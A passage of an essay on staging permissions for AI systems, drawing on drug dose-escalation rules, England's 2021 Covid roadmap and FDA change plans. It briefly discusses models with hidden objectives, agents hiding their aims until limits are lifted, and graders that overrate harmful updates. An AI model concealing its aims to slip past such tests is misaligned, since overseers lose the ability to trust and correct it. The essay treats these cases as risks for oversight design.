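In a passage quoted by Ortutay, Amodei proposes "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. Johnson reports that he is open to limits on computing power but more enthusiastic about capability thresholds because they create an incentive to build safer technology. Amodei also suggests that a federal standards centre could decide when a pause is warranted.

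| Proposal | What an outsider has to judge | What a developer gains under the rule by making its system safer |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power for AI research | How the company used its computers | Nothing |
| Six-month wait before research use | Whether a use counts as AI research | Nothing |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | Whether the model has reached the threshold and the safeguards match it | It can train or release the model sooner |
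| Limit on a company's total risk (AI Futures Project, August) | How dangerous the company's whole operation is | It can proceed sooner, by whatever method reduces the risk |

The incentive is real, as the Georgia prisoners showed when they lost theirs. But the proposals that reward safety also demand the most from the assessor, and they reward persuasive arguments as well as safe systems. Amodei's thresholds closely resemble the promise that Anthropic dropped from its policy in February. Anthropic dropped it partly because it feared that rivals would race ahead, and a law would remove that fear by binding them too. Its other reason was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a law wouldn't change that.

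Amodei wants the government to follow a well-defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replies that contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to judge the risks of their own work.

The two sides disagree partly about how often an assessor would accept a safety case for an unsafe system, and researchers can measure that rate. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Four teams and one planted fault are a small sample, and a newer model might hide its aims better. But repeated trials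 on safety cases for systems with known faults would give assessors some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein believed experts need.

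## Combining dates, tests and discretion

Researchers giving a new cancer drug to people for the first time face much the same problem as a developer planning a series of permission steps. A low dose may not treat the cancer, a high one may injure the patient, and nobody knows beforehand where the danger begins, so they start with a small dose and raise it in stages. They fix the rule for changing doses before the trial starts, but each patient's dose depends on what happened to earlier patients.

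### Two rules for raising a dose

The researchers are looking for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest one at which serious side effects remain acceptably rare. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies* describes the traditional "3+3" rule:

1. Give the lowest dose to three patients.
2. If none of them has a serious side effect, give the next dose up to three new patients.
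3. If one of them does, give the same dose to three more, and go up only if none of those three has one.
4. If two or more patients on a dose have one, stop, and take the dose below as the maximum.

A trial of four doses needs at most 24 patients under this rule, and anyone can follow it without a computer. But three or six patients per dose provide little evidence. Suppose a dose would seriously harm half of all patients. The first three patients would all be unharmed 12.5 percent of the time. Exactly one would be harmed another 37.5 percent of the time, and in 12.5 percent of those cases the next three would all be unharmed. The dose would therefore get a false pass about 17 percent of the time, and the researchers would go on to an even higher one.

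The continual reassessment method starts from an estimate of how risk rises with dose. Researchers update it after each patient and give the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target. In a simplified version, the target is 25 percent, and the researchers start with two possible risk curves, one mild and one harsh, that they consider equally likely.

| Dose | Risk if mild | Risk if harsh | Estimate at the start | After three patients without side effects on dose 2 | After a side effect in the next patient, on dose 3 |
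|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 37.5% | 34.2% | 38.4% |

The first patient gets dose 2, because 17.5 is closer to the target of 25 than 37.5 is. Three patients in a row without side effects lower the probability of the harsh curve from 50 to 37 percent. Dose 3 is now slightly closer to the target, so the fourth patient gets it. If that patient has a serious side effect, the probability of the harsh curve rises to 54 percent and the dose goes back to 2 for the fifth patient. Both changes happen without anyone using discretion.

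In simulations, the continual reassessment method often does better. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* reports the average results of one comparison:

| True maximum dose (mg/m²) | Rule | Estimated maximum | Patients needed | Patients with serious side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3+3 | 86.7 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | Continual reassessment | 99.2 | 13.4 | 2.8 |
| 150 | 3+3 | 125 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
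| 150 | Continual reassessment | 141 | 15.5 | 2.5 |

The 3+3 rule tends to stop at too low a dose, so later patients may get less of the drug than they could tolerate. *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2021) cites the same team's earlier reanalysis of a cancer drug trial, in which six versions of the method would each have put fewer patients on doses that were too weak or too toxic.

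The continual reassessment method's advantage over the 3+3 rule seems to depend on having many doses and a good first estimate. In *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, Hinsley simulated trials with only three doses. The 3+3 rule found the right dose 46 percent of the time on average, and the continual reassessment method found it 36 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the first estimate and on how many patients the researchers treated between updates. With a poor first estimate, the method could do much worse than the 3+3 rule.

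Most researchers have kept to simpler rules. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) reviews 84 trials, of which 49 percent used 3+3 and 7 percent used a modified form of continual reassessment. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013) suggest in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* that 3+3 and similar rules may still be used only because they are easy to explain.

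A developer would usually have few steps, as in Hinsley's simulations, and a poor first estimate. It would also have no equivalent of a dose. A higher dose of the same drug is generally more toxic, so a reaction to dose 2 helps predict the reaction to dose 3. It is much less clear how well an agent's record with supervised coding predicts its behavior when it runs AI research alone. Until developers know more, a simple rule that people can check is probably the better choice.

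### Time for harm to appear

Dose rules work only if researchers see the results from one patient before they treat the next. On 13 March 2006 in London, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six received the drug and two a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions followed one another at 10-minute intervals.

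Five of the six men who got the drug developed severe headaches, at least 50 minutes and typically an hour after the infusion. The last man received his dose at 9 a.m., so almost all of them had the drug before the first could have shown symptoms. Within 16 hours, all six were critically ill with failing lungs and kidneys. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support for long periods.

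The interval had been planned in advance. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found that neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee had questioned it, though the application mentioned a small risk of a dangerous immune reaction. The volunteers' information sheet said that the staff would stagger the infusions "for practical reasons". An official expert group later recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to only one person and leaving enough time for a reaction to develop, as CORDIS reported in *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*.

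A two-hour gap would have been long enough for staff to see the first symptoms but not the laboratory results, because they took blood eight hours after the infusion and sent it elsewhere for analysis. The Society therefore wanted each trial plan to justify the interval between patients and state how long safety results take to come back.

For an AI system, a minimum interval between exposures must be long enough for harm to appear and for someone to notice it and stop the next exposure. Suppose a developer gives an agent to a new hospital every Monday. The agent's mistakes in patient records take three weeks to cause visible trouble, and the developer's staff take another week to trace the cause. By then four hospitals have the agent and a fifth is about to get it. With a five-week interval, only the first would have been exposed. Waiting helps only if somebody is watching the first hospital,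 so the rule should name that person as well as the number of weeks.

### England's 2021 plan

In February 2021 the British government published a plan for lifting England's Covid restrictions in four steps, beginning with schools on 8 March. The UK Government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) gave each later step a "no earlier than" date and left at least five weeks between steps. It took about four weeks for the effects of one step to show up in the data, and the government wanted to give people another week's notice of the next. Before each step, ministers would apply four tests:

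1. The vaccination programme was continuing successfully.
2. Vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths sufficiently.
3. Infection rates did not risk a surge that would put unsustainable pressure on hospitals.
4. New variants had not fundamentally changed the assessment of the risks.

The plan's structure resembles *Rolling Thresholds*, which sets an earliest date for each increase and a requirement to meet first. But the plan's four tests contained no numbers, so ministers had to decide what counted as sufficient or unsustainable.

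The last step was due no earlier than 21 June. On 14 June, the COVID-19 Taskforce's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) judged that England had met the first two tests but not the fourth, and that it was uncertain whether England had met the third. The Delta variant made up 96 percent of recently analysed cases, and infections were doubling about every 13 days. Ministers moved the step to 19 July, with a review a week before. They also planned to look at the data after two weeks and go ahead early if there was a clear sign that England could meet the tests.

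Modelling suggested that the four-week delay would lower the peak of infections leading to hospital admissions by 30 to 50 percent, because more people would be vaccinated and schools would be about to close for the summer. It also suggested that a shorter delay would do much less and that a longer one would add little. A waiting period for an AI model could be justified in the same way if the developer needed, say, six weeks to install a better monitoring system.

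Ministers still allowed some smaller steps while they delayed the larger one. They removed the 30-person limit on weddings at venues that followed Covid safety rules, and let 10 to 15 large events go ahead with bigger crowds, provided people showed their Covid status. The events were meant to provide evidence about whether such checks worked.

On 12 July, with more than 30,000 new cases a day, the Prime Minister said there was no "obvious date for unlocking" (*PM statement at coronavirus press conference* (2021)). The government still went ahead on 19 July. In a press release reprinted by nen.press, it said that England had met all four tests and that the link between cases and deaths had weakened. Although Delta had not gone away, ministers could say that new variants had not changed their assessment of the risks, presumably because that assessment now included Delta. The test's loose wording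 let them use their judgment, but it also makes it hard for others to check whether they applied it consistently.

The public announcement was also worded less carefully than the plan. The Prime Minister's Office (2021) said in June that the step would be delayed "by up to four weeks". This sounds like a promise that restrictions would end by 19 July, although the review a week before that date could in principle have led to another delay. The Reserve Bank of Australia's use of "2024" also sounded like a firmer commitment than it was.

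### Approving a change before it exists

American law generally requires the maker of a medical device to get the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect safety. This is awkward for AI software, which its makers may want to retrain several times a year. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes when it reviews the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without coming back. The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

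- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop and test each change, and what result counts as a pass.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the retrained software passes, the manufacturer can install it. In a second scenario, the retrained software can also predict emergencies before they begin, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan contains no test for predictions, so this change needs a new application.

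A conditional schedule for AI permissions could treat surprises the same way. If a model passed the stated test but also showed an important ability the schedule didn't mention, the step would go back to a case-by-case decision. The FDA's example is easier because the manufacturer has to apply if it wants to sell the new ability, while an AI developer might prefer not to look for abilities outside the schedule.

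Under the guidance, if a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and not make the change. It may test again only if an investigation finds that the cause lay outside the plan, such as a broken scanner that spoiled the images. This distinction is sensible, but the manufacturer carries out the investigation itself and has an interest in finding an outside cause. The manufacturer also compares each new version with both the previous one and the original, which makes it harder for many small losses in performance to add up unnoticed.

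A manufacturer's discretion under these plans is mostly limited to leaving out approved changes, which doesn't count as departing from the plan. If it goes beyond the plan, it will probably need a new application, and selling the altered device without one can lead to seizure or an injunction. Changes to the plan itself generally need the FDA's approval too. An AI developer that can publish a weaker policy on the day it releases a model has no comparable restraint.

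These plans suit limited changes that someone can describe and test in advance. The FDA wants each plan to include only a few changes and expects them to keep the device within its intended use. Letting a coding assistant do the same kind of task with less supervision might qualify, but giving it a role in building its successor would be closer to introducing a new device.

### Trying an update under limited permissions

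Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a procedure for agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. It separates passing a test from getting full permission:

1. The agent proposes an update, and the operator freezes that version.
2. The operator tests it on new tasks. It has to be clearly better at one chosen goal and not much worse at any protected ability.
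3. It must also pass fixed checks, such as limits on which tools it can use. A high score can't make up for failing one of these.
4. The update then runs as a "canary", with few users, limited tools or a cap on its actions.
5. If it meets criteria set before the trial, it replaces the old version. Otherwise the old version returns.

The agent may not change itself during the canary trial, because the version on trial would then differ from the one that passed the test. The operator has to specify in advance what would stop the trial and who can stop it. An agent that only summarises documents might serve a small share of real users, but one that can alter records should perhaps need a person's approval for each action. If the evidence is inconclusive, the operator keeps the old version.

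Part of the design corrects for graders that overrate updates. In one simulation, half of the proposed updates were harmful and the automatic grader overrated every update. Without the correction, the operator accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. When the operator measured the grader's error on separate tasks and subtracted it, they accepted no harmful updates in any run. But the correction needed a lot of data, and with 5,000 tasks for each measurement, the operator still rejected between a quarter and a half of the good updates. When the tasks used to measure the error weren't typical and made the grader look more accurate than it was, the operator accepted a harmful update in every run.

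Lonkar tested only the statistics, not a real agent, and the canary stage has no mathematical guarantee. The stage's value depends on whether problems appear at a small scale, which is unlikely if faults are rare or if the agent hides its aims until the limits are removed.

The three frameworks make different choices about the same few questions:

| | England's plan | FDA change plans | Lonkar's design |
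|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum interval | Five weeks between steps | None in general | A trial period for each update |
| After a failed test | Wait and review again | No change; retest only if the cause lies outside the plan | Keep the old version |
| If nobody decides | Restrictions lapse | No change | The old version stays |
| Who can delay | Ministers | The manufacturer | Whoever has authority to stop the trial |
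| Who can speed up | Ministers, if the data improve | Nobody, without a new application | No provision |

### Five results from one test

A numerical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a developer is considering one permission step over the next 24 months. The system is unsafe with probability 0.2. If it is safe, granting the permission yields a benefit of 1 for each remaining month. If it is unsafe, granting it yields no benefit and does harm of 100. An available test clears an unsafe system 20 percent of the time and fails a safe one 10 percent of the time.

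A calendar schedule that grants the permission at month 6 leaves 18 months of benefit. Its expected value is 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 100 = −5.6, so the developer would do better never to grant the permission.

With one test at month 6 and no retest, 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones get the permission. The value is 0.8 × 0.9 × 18 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 12.96 − 4 = 8.96.

It seems harsh to reject a safe system forever because of one unlucky result. Suppose the developer may therefore test at months 6, 9, 12 and 15 and grant the permission at the first pass. If each result is independent of the others, a safe system's average benefit is

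0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 15 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 12 + 0.001 × 0.9 × 9 = 17.67

An unsafe system now has four chances to pass, and the probability that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. The rule is worth 0.8 × 17.67 − 0.2 × 0.59 × 100, or about 2.3, roughly a quarter of the single test's value.

A stricter rule after a failure works better. If the system fails at month 6, it has to pass at both month 9 and month 12. A safe system's average benefit is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 0.81 × 12 = 17.17. An unsafe system is approved with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.232. The rule is worth 0.8 × 17.17 − 0.2 × 0.232 × 100 = 9.1.

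| Rule | Benefit from safe systems | Harm from unsafe systems | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant at month 6 regardless | 14.40 | 20.00 | −5.6 |
| One test, no retest | 12.96 | 4.00 | 8.96 |
| Up to four independent tests, grant at the first pass | 14.13 | 11.81 | 2.3 |
| After a failure, require two passes | 13.74 | 4.64 | 9.1 |
| Up to four tests, but an unsafe system always gets the same result | 14.13 | 4.00 | 10.1 |

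Retesting does badly in the third row because two in three systems that fail the first test are unsafe, compared with one in five of all systems before testing. If a system that failed then passes at month 9, the chance that it is unsafe is still 31 percent, and granting the permission would lose about 20 on average. If it passes at both months 9 and 12, the chance falls to 9 percent, and granting the permission gains about 2 on average. This small gain disappears if the harm is more than about 121, in which case the developer should accept the first failure as final or find a better test.

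The order reverses in the last row because retesting an unsafe system there always gives the same result. This might happen if the test looks at a behaviour that the system's fault never affects. Unsafe systems that pass get through on the first test, so retesting lets no more of them through, but it gives safe systems that failed by bad luck another chance. Four tests are then worth 0.8 × 17.67 − 4, or about 10.1, and easy retesting is the best of these rules.

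Real tests will probably fall between fully fixed and fully independent results. If some unsafe systems get the same result every time and the rest get independent results, the four-test rule beats the single test only when more than 85 percent of unsafe systems have fixed results, and it beats the two-pass rule only above about 94 percent. A developer can investigate this by running the same test several times on systems with planted faults. Without such evidence, the developer should require more after a failure than it did at first.

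If safe systems also always got the same result, retesting would gain nothing, and all three rules that use the test would be worth 8.96. If the developer retrains the system between tests, a later pass means more only if the retraining removed the fault. The stopping boundaries used in clinical trials don't settle this question, because they depend on the thing under test staying the same.

### Delaying and speeding up

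Most schedules need some discretion because a developer or regulator may know something that the test missed. A reviewer who wants to change the timing, like one who wants to overrule a test result, needs much stronger evidence in one direction than in the other.

Suppose the system has passed at month 6, which leaves a 5.3 percent chance that it is unsafe. A reviewer could test it again at month 9 and grant the permission only if it passes a second time. Waiting loses 4.5 on average if the system is safe and saves 80 if it is unsafe, so the extra test is worthwhile if the chance that the system is unsafe is above about 5.3 percent. That is almost exactly the chance after one pass, so even a fairly weak reason for suspicion, such as an odd entry in the system's records, would justify the delay.

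Suppose the reviewer wants to skip the test and grant the permission at month 3. Compared with waiting for the test, this gains 4.8 if the system is safe and loses 80 if it isn't. To justify skipping the test, the reviewer would have to be more than 94 percent sure that the system is safe, and the starting estimate is only 80 percent. A reviewer with enough evidence to be that sure could usually show it to an outsider, as the audited exception to a spending cap described earlier would require.

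Permissions can sometimes be expanded early without skipping a test. If the same test is ready at month 3, using it then raises the value from 8.96 to 11.12. But a hurried test may be less accurate, and the gain disappears if it clears more than 31 percent of unsafe systems instead of 20 percent. In June 2021, England's ministers gave themselves roughly this safer kind of power to speed up. They could take the last step before the four-week pause ended, but only if the data showed that England could meet the tests.

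Waiving a test should also require more reviewers to agree than ordering a delay. Suppose three reviewers each make the wrong call one time in ten, independently. If any one of them can order a three-month delay, a safe system will be delayed needlessly 27 percent of the time, for an average delay of about 0.8 months. If any one of them could waive the test, they would wrongly waive it just as often, and the harm would be far greater. Requiring all three to agree to a waiver reduces that figure to 0.1 percent. Reviewers who share an employer or rely on the same briefing will make many of the same mistakes, so at least one should come from outside the developer.

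Incentives strengthen the case for treating the power to expand permissions early differently from the power to delay. A developer loses money when it waits, so it is much more likely to abuse the first power than the second. A regulator might abuse the power to delay, if only to avoid ever making a hard decision. It should have to give a reason and a fixed length for each delay, and a second body should have to approve any renewal. When a delay runs out, somebody should have to decide whether to grant the permission, because if it took effect automatically, the developer could get it just by waiting.

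Emergencies are the hardest case for strict limits on speed. A hospital under attack by hackers, for example, may need a restricted model immediately. One waiting-period proposal lets an auditor release one named version for one incident. This is a reasonable approach, provided that the permission ends with the incident.

### Silence and withdrawal

Several sets of England's restrictions were due to expire before 19 July, so the government had to extend them and win a vote in Parliament to keep them in force. Expiry by default makes sense when a state is restricting people's freedom, because the state should have to keep justifying the restrictions. For a permission step that could do serious harm, it is usually better for the restriction to stay in place unless someone decides to lift it.

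Suppose the test in the example is due at month 6 but slips to month 9. If the reviewer's silence counts as refusal, the developer waits and the value falls from 8.96 to 6.8. If silence counts as approval, the system gets its permission at month 6 untested, and the value falls to −5.6. A deadline for a written answer can stop a slow reviewer from blocking a good system by saying nothing, but the reviewer has to be allowed to answer "not enough evidence yet". Otherwise the deadline may lead to rushed approvals like those Carpenter and colleagues found at the FDA.

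The developer also needs a way to withdraw permissions. The harm of 100 assumes that nobody can intervene once the system has its permission. If the developer could reliably withdraw the permission in time to limit the harm to 20, granting it on the first day without any test would be worth 0.8 × 24 − 0.2 × 20 = 15.2, more than any rule in the table, while the two-pass rule would be worth 12.8. For harms that people can notice and stop quickly, spending on withdrawal may therefore do more good than spending on testing.

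Withdrawal is harder to carry out than to promise. Lonkar recommends testing the procedure in advance, with copies of the old version, its memory and its tool settings, because restoring old instructions may not be enough if the update has changed stored data. Before the trial, the operator should also identify actions that nobody can undo, such as making a payment or sending an email, and require a person's approval for them for longer than for other actions.

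Customers also have to be ready to work without the agent, or the developer will hesitate to withdraw the permission, as in the earlier example of the hospital group that was short of staff. The developer could require a hospital to practise running without the agent for a day every few months as a condition of the permission. If the practice shows that the hospital would need three weeks before it could manage alone, the developer should consider how much harm an unsafe agent could do in three weeks when deciding whether to grant the permission at all.
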